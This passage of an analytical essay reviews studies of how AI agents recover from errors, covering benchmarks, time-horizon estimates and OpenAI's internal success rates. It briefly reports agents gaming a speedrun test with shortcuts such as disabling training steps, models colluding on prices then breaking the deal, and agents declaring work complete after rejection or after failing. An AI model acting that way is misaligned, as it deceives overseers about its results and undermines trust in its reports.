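This produced 2,250 starting states across 100 tasks. The agent sees the task and its own recent history, receives no warning, and has up to 100 more steps. In one original run, a document listed ten award categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. In another, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 failed to open a user's order history at step 3 and built on that mistake until step 43, when it reported that it had placed his usual lunch order.

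The failures fall into 12 types, which Hu and colleagues put into four groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Types of error |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 21.2% | inventing data (9.1%); working on the wrong records or period (8.1%); misunderstanding the goal (3.9%) |
| Perception | 36.1% | acting without useful effect (12.6%); misjudging progress (9.7%); misreading the state of a page or tool (8.0%); misreading a visible detail (5.8%) |
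| Execution | 19.1% | choosing the wrong button or control (7.3%); missing the right one (6.0%); entering wrong text or values (5.8%) |
| Termination | 23.5% | running out of steps (12.7%); stopping too early (10.8%) |

Most of these are silent errors. Half of them took 17 steps or more to become visible, and in 60% of the failures that became visible, the first clear sign came at the last step. The "running out of steps" type is less relevant to recovery, because an agent that ran out of steps and then receives 100 more may only need to continue, with nothing to repair.

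Hu and colleagues measured whether each agent recognised a problem in the work it had inherited, and whether it completed the task in at least one of three runs. The table shows these results alongside the same agents' success on the original MyPCBench tasks from a clean start. The last two columns are simple averages over the six takeover points.

| Agent | Damaged states | Completes the task from a clean start | Recognises the error | Completes the task after the error |
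|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 85% | 24% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 175 | 67% | 13% | 12% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 18% | 28% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 9% | 20% | 0.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 5% | 20% | 0.2% |

Much of the drop from 85% to 22% has causes other than the inherited mistake. The clean-start tasks are shorter, and an agent that completes 85% of single tasks would complete only about 61% of chains of three, even with no mistake to inherit. Each agent also took over only runs that it had already failed, so the strongest agents faced the few workflows that they found hardest.

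Clean-start scores are a poor predictor of which agents recognise their errors. Kimi K3 recognised its errors least often, although it completed two-thirds of the clean-start tasks, while OpenCUA-72B completed 5% of them and recognised more of its errors. Hu and colleagues conclude from such cases that strong clean-start performance doesn't imply reliable recovery. But clean-start scores do seem to predict roughly which agents will complete a task after an error, since the agents rank in nearly the same order on both measures. Only Claude Opus 4.8 is out of place, and with about 23 states per takeover point, a single task changes its score by at least four percentage points.

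Agents did only slightly better when they recognised the error. On average, they passed a final automatic check in 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised a problem and in 12.2% of those in which they didn't. Many agents that noticed something wrong left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. However, the researchers looked for recognition only in the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the takeover, so they counted an agent that found the mistake later as unaware. Late recognition probably explains some of the successes in the runs counted as unaware. In other successful runs, the agent may have completed the task without having to deal with the mistake.

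### Training on recovery

Hu and colleagues also trained a model to recover from mistakes, which gives better evidence on whether ordinary tests depend on recovery. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples, each starting with a history that contains an uncorrected mistake and continuing to a completed task. They trained a comparison copy on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows.

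| Training | Recognises inherited errors | MyPCBench tasks completed from a clean start | Odysseys tasks completed from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Odysseys is a set of tasks on live websites, outside the environment used for training. On both benchmarks, learning to recover raised success from a clean start more than twice as much as learning from successful runs did. This supports the view that the ability to recover raises scores on ordinary tests, including METR's, even if nobody adds obstacles.

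The result has other possible explanations. When the base model couldn't recover even with hints, the researchers let a teacher model try, so some of the recovery examples came from a different and perhaps better agent. The examples may also have taught the model to check its work as it went, which would help it avoid mistakes as well as fix them. Complete recovery remained rare even after training. The trained model finished 1.9% of the tasks it took over after the base model had failed, compared with 0.2% before training.

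When the trained model took over Kimi K3's failed attempts right after the root cause, it completed 16.6% of the tasks. Kimi K3 itself completed 11.6% from the same states, although it is far stronger from a clean start. Because both models started from the same states, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. But the comparison favours the trained model, because the states include only mistakes that Kimi K3 had already shown it tends to miss.

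### Taking over another agent's failed run

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) reports a simpler experiment with larger changes in ranking. Letta, which builds agents with long-term memory, had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the failed runs. Five stronger models then had to complete those tasks from where GPT-4o mini had stopped, with its broken files and, in the full version of the test, the record of its commands.

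On average, the models completed 26.3% of the original tasks and 11.2% of the damaged ones. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the original tasks, with 34.8%, but third on the damaged ones. GPT-5 came first on the damaged tasks despite completing only 20.2% of the original ones. o4-mini was the weakest on the original tasks but recovered much better than GPT-4.1. Letta and the later conference paper, *Recovery-Bench*, both conclude that recovery is a separate ability.

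Part of the fall from 26.3% to 11.2% may come from the choice of tasks. The damaged set leaves out every task that GPT-4o mini completed, which were presumably the easy ones. If GPT-4o mini had completed 10% of the tasks, and the stronger models always completed these too, their clean-start average on the remaining tasks would be about 18%. This selection can't easily explain why GPT-5 overtook Claude 4 Sonnet, but a few changes in rank among five models aren't strong evidence of a separate ability. All five models are also more than a year old.

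Letta also varied what the second agent received. The damaged files alone lowered success considerably. Adding a summary of the first agent's actions lowered it further, and the full record lowered it most. These further drops are consistent with self-conditioning, although the mistakes were another model's and some of the agents reasoned before acting.

The obstacle in this test falls between an external surprise and the agent's own error. It is external because someone else broke the files in the workspace. But once the full record of commands is in the agent's context, the agent is in much the same position as if it had made the mistake itself.

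### Errors with and without a message

In *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents face some problems that produce clear error messages and others that produce none. The researchers, most of them at Tencent, put 14 AI models into a shared survival game for seven hours. Each model controlled one character through the same scaffold and had to find food, make tools, build a shelter and fight through dungeons. The consequences of every action persist in the game, so agents can't get wasted materials back.

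Most models recovered when the game displayed an error. Every character that ran out of food eventually found some and ate. Every model that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a valid site. Of the models that lacked materials for an item or lost a fight, all but one later made an item or won a fight. These models' overall scores ranged from 18.5 to 48.7, so eventual recovery from explicit errors hardly separates strong agents from weak ones.

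The models differ in how quickly they recover. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections for invalid building sites, whereas stronger models soon changed the programs they had written to control their characters. METR's pass/fail scoring would treat fast and slow recoveries alike as long as the models finished within the limits of the run.

The models did worse when no message prompted them. A finished shelter needs 37 parts and a door lock, but the game counts only the parts. The lock takes only two pieces of wood and one of stone, and its instructions are on the same page as the shelter's. Five models completed all 37 parts. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder then fitted the lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra went on to other things. Similarly, ten models learned to sow, harvest and cook, but none cooked more than one kind of meal.

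Lin and colleagues interpret the missing locks as details that the models lost during hundreds of gathering and hauling actions. That is plausible, but the models chose their own goals after the tutorial, so some may have decided that a lock wasn't worth the effort. The study also ran each model only once, in one shared world. It had no version of the game without obstacles, so we can't check whether success in that version predicts recovery.

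Other work suggests that agents depend on being told about their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites the finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless they get outside feedback. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* classifies by type about 4,000 errors from 1,805 coding runs, such as calling a command that doesn't exist. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors and failed runs 2.71, and agents recovered from 95% of the errors in successful runs.

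Snorkel AI concludes from this that recovery matters more than avoiding errors. But successful runs are bound to have a high recovery rate, because a run can't succeed without getting past every error that could have stopped it. The similar number of errors in both groups is more informative, though extracting errors from transcripts tends to find those that produced a message and miss silent ones.

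### Trouble from outside

So far, most of the obstacles have been mistakes by an agent. Tests with external surprises are less informative about recovery because they measure it together with other skills. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a job made of simple parts, such as ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying a daily fee. The second version adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems.

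None of these steps is hard, but a small mistake can do lasting damage. For example, if a delivery never arrives but the agent records it as received, the agent may stop reordering and go on paying the daily fee for an empty machine. An unexpected outside problem has then become the agent's own error, and there may be no error message to reveal it. The agent has to work out from falling sales that its records are wrong.

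The score is the money the agent ends up with, averaged over five runs, so it doesn't measure recovery separately. An agent that handles every late delivery well could still finish with less than one that handles them badly but sets better prices. To isolate the effect of recovery, Andon Labs would have to run the same year with honest suppliers and punctual deliveries.

The newest results come from a competitive version, in which agents run rival machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 had finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. This was an external surprise for any rival that had relied on the agreement, and METR's tasks can't produce this kind of surprise because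 they involve no other agents. The balances can't be compared directly with those from the single-agent version, which has no competitors to drive down prices.

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) built a test specifically for external surprises, which an agent may handle less well than its own coding errors.

| Test | Obstacle | Kind | Does clean-start performance predict recovery? |
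|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | wrong answers planted in the model's history | own error, silent | unknown, since the test measures whether errors spread and not whether models repair them |
| Hu and colleagues | a mistake from the agent's own failed run | own error, mostly silent | roughly for completing the task, poorly for recognising the error |
| Letta | files and commands from another model's failed run | between own error and external surprise | poorly, since the ranking of five models changed |
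| Lin and colleagues | rejected actions, hunger and lost fights; forgotten details | own errors, some explicit and some silent | unknown, since there is no undisturbed version |
| Vending-Bench 2 | dishonest suppliers and delivery problems | external surprises, which can lead to silent errors | unknown, since there is no undisturbed version |

### A test that would give a time horizon

None of these tests yields a time horizon. They measure length in steps, hours of play or simulated days, and they don't relate an agent's success to the time people need for the same damaged tasks. Researchers could measure how much surprises shorten a horizon by running the same timed tasks with and without a surprise.

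Experimenters would start with tasks of many different lengths that people have already been timed on, and make a second version of each with an unexpected change partway through. In a data-conversion task, for example, a column might be renamed after the agent first reads the file. An event in the run should trigger the change, because agents usually work faster than people and might finish before a change scheduled for a fixed time. Other people would then attempt the second versions to check that they are still possible and measure how much longer they take. Each agent would attempt both versions several times with the same scaffold. Chen and colleagues report that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete, so switching scaffolds between versions could hide the effect of the surprise or produce a similar one.

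METR's experiment with a messier version of one task had much the same design, including separate human times for the two versions, but a single task isn't enough to estimate a time horizon. Letta's test also compares clean and damaged versions of the same kind of task. It would come close to this design if Letta reported results for both versions of exactly the same tasks and added human times.

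Using the same tasks in both conditions makes a small study much more informative, because most of the variation in METR's data is between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. Suppose an agent passes 24 of 40 tasks without a surprise and 18 of the same 40 with one, and that six tasks changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. If surprises made no difference, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. With two different sets of 40 tasks, a gap at least as large as 24 to 18 would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

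The results would also give a rough recovery rate. If an agent passes 65% of one-hour tasks undisturbed and 35% with one surprise, it overcomes about 54% of the surprises (35 divided by 65), assuming they don't affect the rest of the work. In the arrival-and-recovery model, ordinary pass/fail results aren't enough to calculate this rate.

A third version of each task could separate noticing a surprise from dealing with it. The instructions would mention the change in advance, so the agent would have the same extra work but nothing to discover. If the agent in the example passed 55% of these tasks, the extra work would account for 10 points of its loss, and the failure to notice or react would account for the other 20. Hu and colleagues' test materials include a similar warning, which tells the agent that the earlier work contains serious errors but not where they are.

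Recovery from an agent's own errors is harder to test fairly. In CUA-Recovery, each agent has to repair its own past mistakes, which are realistic but differ from agent to agent. Giving all agents the same mistakes makes their results comparable, but some agents will face errors they would never have made. A study could include both kinds of test and report the results separately.

How much a surprise shortens the measured horizon depends on which tasks people were timed on. If they were timed on the disturbed tasks, as in METR's usual method, the horizon shortens only if the surprise hurts agents more than it slows people down. Using times from the undisturbed tasks makes the horizon reflect the full drop in agents' performance.

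The number of surprises matters even more. Suppose the agent in the example has a two-hour horizon on undisturbed tasks, a success curve with β = 0.6, and a 54% chance of overcoming any surprise. If every task contained one surprise, however short the task, the agent could pass at most 54% of tasks. Its 50% horizon, in undisturbed human time, would fall to about six minutes, and it would have no 80% horizon. If surprises came at random about once per hour of human time, its 50% horizon would be about 44 minutes. To choose between these assumptions, researchers would need to count how often surprises occur in real projects of different lengths.

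## Time horizons on less structured work

Until someone runs a paired test like this, the closest substitute is to compare agents' horizons on different kinds of work. A maths problem comes with exact instructions, whereas a research project may have a vague goal and give little feedback. If horizons are shorter on less structured work, unexpected obstacles could be the reason, but so could less feedback, stricter judges, having to read a screen instead of text, or the need for expensive experiments.

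### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark reported results by task or difficulty level, METR fitted its usual logistic curve. Where it reported only an overall score, METR assumed a steepness of β = 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

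This time, METR also adjusted for failed human attempts. People completed 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, so METR divided the human times by 0.72, which raised them by 38%.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, contest maths, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
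| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

The result for contest maths is useful because nothing external can go wrong, such as the question changing while the model works or a colleague overwriting a file. A model may still try an approach that fails, so it needs some ability to recover from its own errors. But horizons in contest maths were about as long as in METR's software suite, so a model could reach a horizon of an hour or two without facing an external surprise. The comparison doesn't show that surprises are harmless, since developers may have trained their models more heavily on maths.

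Tesla's driving system improved most slowly, and driving is the domain with the most external surprises. Most of a drive is routine, and something unusual on the road often ends a good run. METR notes that the average time between failures is already a sensible measure for self-driving, and it is close to a direct measure of the hazard rate. Coping with surprises may improve more slowly than other abilities, but the slow progress could also have other causes, because a car has to perceive its surroundings and react within moments, and it runs on a different kind of AI system from METR's agents. If a human driver takes over when something goes wrong, we don't learn whether the car would have recovered.

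METR found two cases where a time horizon made little sense. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that its accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This estimate is weak evidence of how well the model could work alone for 1,000 minutes, because a question about a long film may need no more steps than a question about a short clip. METR suspects that length predicts difficulty only when longer tasks have more steps that must all succeed.

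The other case is SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices. o1's success rate did not correlate significantly with a job's price. Kwa found this puzzling because price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and he wrote months later that he still didn't know the reason. Clients may also pay more for urgency or importance, which wouldn't make a job harder for an agent. Until someone times people on these jobs, we can't tell whether length fails to predict difficulty on freelance work or price is just a poor measure of length.

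### Perception or recovery in computer use

The gap in visual computer use is the largest in the comparison. The OSWorld paper reports that 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks, and Kwa gives poor perception as an example of why horizons in this domain are so short, so the gap is weak evidence that models cope badly with messy environments.

Differences in clicking accuracy alone can produce a gap this big. Suppose a person clicks once every ten seconds and any wrong click ruins the task. An agent that clicks correctly 90% of the time has a 50% chance of getting through six or seven clicks, which take a person about a minute. An agent with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of getting through 693 clicks, which take a person nearly two hours. If both agents could also repair nine misclicks in ten, both horizons would be about ten times longer, and the ratio between them would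 stay roughly the same.

In practice, perception and recovery are hard to separate. An agent that misreads a screen may click the wrong button, then miss the mistake because it misreads the next screen too. Better perception would prevent some errors and make the rest easier to notice, so recovery would seem to improve even if the agent responded to the problems it noticed in the same way as before.

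Inaccurate clicks probably aren't the whole explanation, though. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, can give agents the structure of a page as text, so they depend less on reading images. METR found horizons about 50 times shorter on WebArena too than in the other domains, and acknowledged that inaccurate clicks might not be the reason. The OSWorld estimate is also very uncertain, because METR had only overall scores and had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer.

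Results from 2026 suggest that horizons are still shorter on computer-use tasks than on software tasks, even though agents have become much better at clicking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the two-minute tasks of OSWorld and 20.6% on the 1.6-hour tasks of OSWorld 2.0. If we treat all tasks in each set as equally long, METR's method for overall scores gives horizons of about 13 and 20 minutes. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, which is 36 to 55 times as long. This comparison is rough, and the 12-hour estimate has a very wide uncertainty interval.

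Poor perception explains this newer gap less convincingly, since agents in OSWorld 2.0 mostly failed by losing track of the task rather than by mishandling single actions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect poor recovery from external surprises. It may also reflect poor memory, since an agent that forgets a constraint can fail even if nothing unexpected happens.

### When people judge the result

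An agent's success rate can fall when a different judge scores the same work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring limits their task suite. It restricts the format of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgments.

One way to measure the effect is to ask the people who maintain a software project whether they would accept code that has passed the automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, for reasons that included poor code quality and departures from the project's conventions.

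If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, an agent that always passed the tests would succeed only 50% of the time. An agent that passed the tests on 90% of short tasks would succeed on 45% of them, so it would have no 50% time horizon. Maintainers are probably more lenient about very small changes, in which case the horizon would exist but be much shorter than the one based on tests.

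However, this comparison would be fair only if people's code went through the same review, since maintainers often send back a colleague's first version too. If human baselines also had to satisfy a maintainer, revision time would count towards the length of each task, and some human attempts that now count as successes would fail. The agent's horizon would probably still shrink, but by less than its success rate alone suggests.

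A rejection for breaking conventions is weak evidence about how well an agent recovers from obstacles. The agent may have fixed several bugs to get its code to pass, then put a function in the wrong file because it didn't know the project's conventions and had no sign that this was a mistake. In a company, a reviewer would point out the mistake, and the agent would get a chance to fix it. A benchmark that ends with the maintainer's verdict doesn't measure whether the agent would do so.

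METR's suite doesn't measure this either, because none of its tasks involves several exchanges with a person. Kwa pointed out that this makes very long horizons ambiguous. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project if it received the feedback a manager normally gives, or it might be able to do the job independently. To work independently, it would have to find many problems that a manager would otherwise point out.

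### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR extended its measurements in November 2026 to longer tasks and to work that is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how public models performed on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's account of the update, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that need judgment than on coding.

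Longer tasks were needed because the best models had begun to pass most of the old ones. METR (2026) had already narrowed the interval around Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon by adding tasks when it moved from TH1 to TH1.1.

But the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, and errors in them can distort the trend. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham had already warned that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if it systematically overestimated or underestimated the length of the long tasks in its earlier suites.

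Obstacles could cause such an error. Suppose a model's horizon rises in a year from 4 hours, measured on tasks that people have completed, to 32 hours, measured on tasks with estimated lengths. That is three doublings, or one every four months. If the estimators forgot about setbacks and the long tasks would really take twice as long, the same model results give a new horizon of 64 hours and a doubling time of three months. If they allowed too much time for setbacks and the tasks would really take half as long, the same results give a horizon of 16 hours and a doubling time of six months.

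The judgment tasks are a bigger change than the longer ones, because the agent gets no feedback from its environment on how well it is doing. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. A programmer can run a script and see it fail, but a proposed evaluation can be useless even if it is complete and well written, perhaps because models could pass it by guessing or because it measures something METR already knows.

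Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These descriptions seem to conflict, but both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard for a competent proposal and "useful" means that METR would want to run the evaluation. Either way, the results don't support the claim that models can now design evaluations as well as METR's staff.

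In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task had no changing environment, no tools that could break and little to recover from. Models can therefore do worse than people on less structured work because their judgment is worse, rather than because they fail to recover from obstacles.

Poor judgment could also make recovery worse, because an agent that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will often fail to notice that its own plan rests on a weak one. But a low score for an evaluation design doesn't show whether the model lacked good ideas or failed to spot the flaws in a promising idea. METR could test which by giving the model the researchers' criticisms and scoring a second version. A large improvement would suggest that the main problem was noticing the flaws. If the second version was no better, the model probably couldn't fix the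 flaws even when told about them.

Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work and said that researchers need to do much more to understand it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that the company's agents had a success rate of only 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours.

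### An open-ended project with dead ends

Few tests of unstructured work show what agents do after a plan fails. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is an exception, because its researchers followed agents through entire projects. They gave questions from two unpublished AI research papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

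In one run, the agent considered six approaches and showed within the first fourteen hours that none of them worked as hoped. It still had 110 hours before the original deadline, but it never revised its approach again. The agent had noticed the obstacle, and finding evidence against its own ideas was good research practice, but it failed at the next part of recovery, coming up with another plan.

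Both runs ended before the agents ran out of resources, with more than half of the API budget unspent. The agents could check how many tokens, how much computing power and how much time they had left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The researchers suggest that agents have a poor sense of what they can do in a few hours because they learned from records of people, who work at a different speed. They also mention another test, PostTrainBench, where someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

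This resembles the "giving up early" category in METR's sample of failed runs, except that this agent had tested its ideas and had results showing that they failed. Two projects can't show how common the problem is. Some of the questions may also have had no good answer within the agents' budget. If so, stopping was reasonable, although announcing a finished paper after a rejection was not.

Newer models seem to be better at dropping wrong ideas, at least in games. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules or the goal. The model has to work these out by guessing and revising the guesses that fail. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, and other models have since done better. These games give much quicker feedback than research does. An agent that learns from a failed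 move within seconds may still get stuck when each attempt takes hours and the result is unclear.

### Comparing what agents and people spend

A time horizon doesn't account for how much an agent spends reaching a solution. METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which counts the cost of every attempt. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

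Let *A(x)* be the improvement an agent achieves after spending *x* dollars, and *H(x)* the improvement people achieve for the same money. The expenditure horizon is the value of *x* above zero at which

$$A(x) = H(x)$$

This assumes that agents do well at first but run out of improvements sooner than people do, which METR considers a good description of agents in earlier tests.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind recent improvements. Both methods suggested that a further 1% gain takes roughly 16 hours of work, which at $150 an hour comes to about $2,500 after rounding. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

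According to The Decoder, the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The human figure for a 1% gain includes that work and the recovery from it, whereas METR's time horizons are based on task lengths that leave out failed human attempts.

METR then gave agents budgets of around $10,000 each and started them from an already highly optimised version of the program, which trained in about 86 seconds. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would be expected to gain about 4% with the same budget. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the project overall.

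GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because they mistook noise in their measurements for progress, and nothing alerted them to the error. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so a useless change sometimes appears to help. Both models kept such changes, and when METR retested their final programs, the programs were no faster than the original. To avoid this error, an agent has to repeat a measurement even when the result looks good. The newer models made real gains, which suggests that they were better at distinguishing progress from noise, or that they found changes with effects large enough to stand out from it.

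Some agents also broke the rules. The Decoder reports that models repeatedly tried shortcuts that looked like improvements in the test but would have been useless in practice, such as turning off parts of the training just before the end. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could be added to the program, though he considered most of them minor adjustments to settings.

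A low expenditure horizon can have several causes besides poor recovery. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents continuous access to powerful computers that they probably used inefficiently. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' gains levelled off. Those gains could have levelled off because the agents kept returning to approaches that had already failed, which would be poor recovery, or because they abandoned each failed idea promptly and ran out of new ones.

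METR favours the second explanation in what it calls the apple-picking model, where possible improvements are apples on a tree. Agents quickly pick the apples they can reach and then stop making progress, while people continue to find others. This would explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if it beats a person on a $1,000 budget, since the second run mostly finds the same improvements. To test whether poor recovery also plays a part, researchers could read the transcripts and add up how much each agent spent on ideas after clear evidence that those ideas didn't work.

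The measure may no longer work for newer agents on some problems. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on experimental research, counting the cost of AI models, computing time and human salaries. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people at lower cost. The two spending curves never crossed within the budgets tested, so the agent had no well-defined expenditure horizon. Human results varied widely, and there was no clear sign that people would overtake the models if everyone had more computing time.

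These results don't necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 has overcome the limits that Opus 4.8 showed on NanoGPT. The tasks differ as well as the models, and METR warns that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems but be unable to improve a program that experts have already optimised for years. On a fresh problem, an agent can make a lot of progress with standard methods before it reaches a serious dead end. To tell whether the newer model is better at continuing after its first ideas fail, we would have to start both models from the same highly optimised program with the same budget.

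## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies' internal records cover agents doing real work rather than test tasks. A researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run has stalled, and the agent has to deal with any vague instructions, outdated files and broken tools it encounters. Benchmark designers try to remove such problems, so these records probably contain more unexpected external obstacles than METR's tasks do. The records are also harder to interpret, because the jobs change from month to month and companies rarely time people on them.

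The most detailed figures come from two OpenAI reports, published in September and November 2026. Google published a similar chart for a single period. In these figures, agents are much less reliable at work than their benchmark horizons suggest. How much of the gap comes from obstacles is disputed.

### How OpenAI counts a success

The September report covers January to July and uses researchers' sessions with coding agents. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need, not by timed human baselines. It didn't explain how it sampled the sessions.

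OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain, which could make the reported success rate quite inaccurate. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Silent errors are a particular problem because a classifier can count them as failures only if something in the records reveals them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

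Human help matters even more for measuring recovery. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Suppose agents complete 30 of 100 long tasks alone and another 35 after someone steps in. Their success rate is 65% if the helped tasks count and 30% if they don't. If the person pointed out a false assumption, the agent didn't notice the obstacle on its own, although it may have done the rest of the recovery.

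But in September, OpenAI didn't define "intervention." A researcher might step in because the agent is stuck, because they have changed their mind about the goal, or because typing a hint is quicker than waiting for the agent to find the problem. In the last case, the agent might have recovered without help. The November report gives success rates without human intervention. These are a better measure of independent work, but they could understate how often agents can recover.

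### Success by length and kind of work

The unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

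OpenAI also estimated success rates for different kinds of work between 1 August and 18 October. In the table, the rates for monitoring runs, launching runs and inference code come from OpenAI, and the others come from TechRadar and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
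|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models (inference) | 25% |

The high rate for monitoring is some evidence that agents can notice problems, which is the first part of recovery. However, an agent monitoring a run has been told to look for problems, and the ones it finds don't disrupt its own plan. When an agent writes inference code, it has to check its own work without being told that anything is wrong. Agents might also do better at monitoring because the tasks are shorter, or because they only have to report problems, not fix them.

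The low rates at the bottom of the table are mostly for building things or getting them to run. Such work gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that later steps depend on, so poor recovery could explain the low rates, but so could lack of skill. An agent that doesn't know how to write fast code for a particular chip would fail even if nothing unexpected happened.

### A check on length

If length alone determined success and the hazard rate were constant, as in Ord's original model, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. The four-to-eight-hour tasks are about twice as long as the two-to-four-hour tasks, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones (0.46 × 0.46). The actual rate is 35%. In the March figures, the expected rate is 5% and the actual rate is 13%.

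Mixed difficulty, which can flatten METR's curves, could produce this result too. Suppose the two-to-four-hour tasks are split evenly between two kinds, and agents succeed 83% of the time on one kind and 9% on the other, for an average of 46%. Doubling the length squares each rate, giving 69% and 1%, which average 35%.

This explanation is plausible, since OpenAI's success rates vary widely with the kind of work, but the variation in the table is too small to explain the whole gap. If the eight kinds were equally common, and their success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks varied as much as those in the table, the expected rate on the longer tasks would rise from 21% to only about 25%. To explain the rest, tasks within each kind would also have to differ a lot. That wouldn't be surprising, since "building research infrastructure" could mean adding a setting to a program or redesigning how thousands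 of processors share data.

The check has other weaknesses. Tasks in the longer band may cluster near four hours. If the typical lengths were 3.5 hours in the shorter band and 4.7 in the longer one, a constant hazard would predict 35%, which matches the observed figure. Errors in the estimates would have a similar effect. Researchers may also be choosier about long tasks and delegate only those that seem to suit an agent. Finally, the hazard might really fall during a task. The comparison suggests that the kind of work matters as well as length, but it can't rule out these alternatives.

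### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

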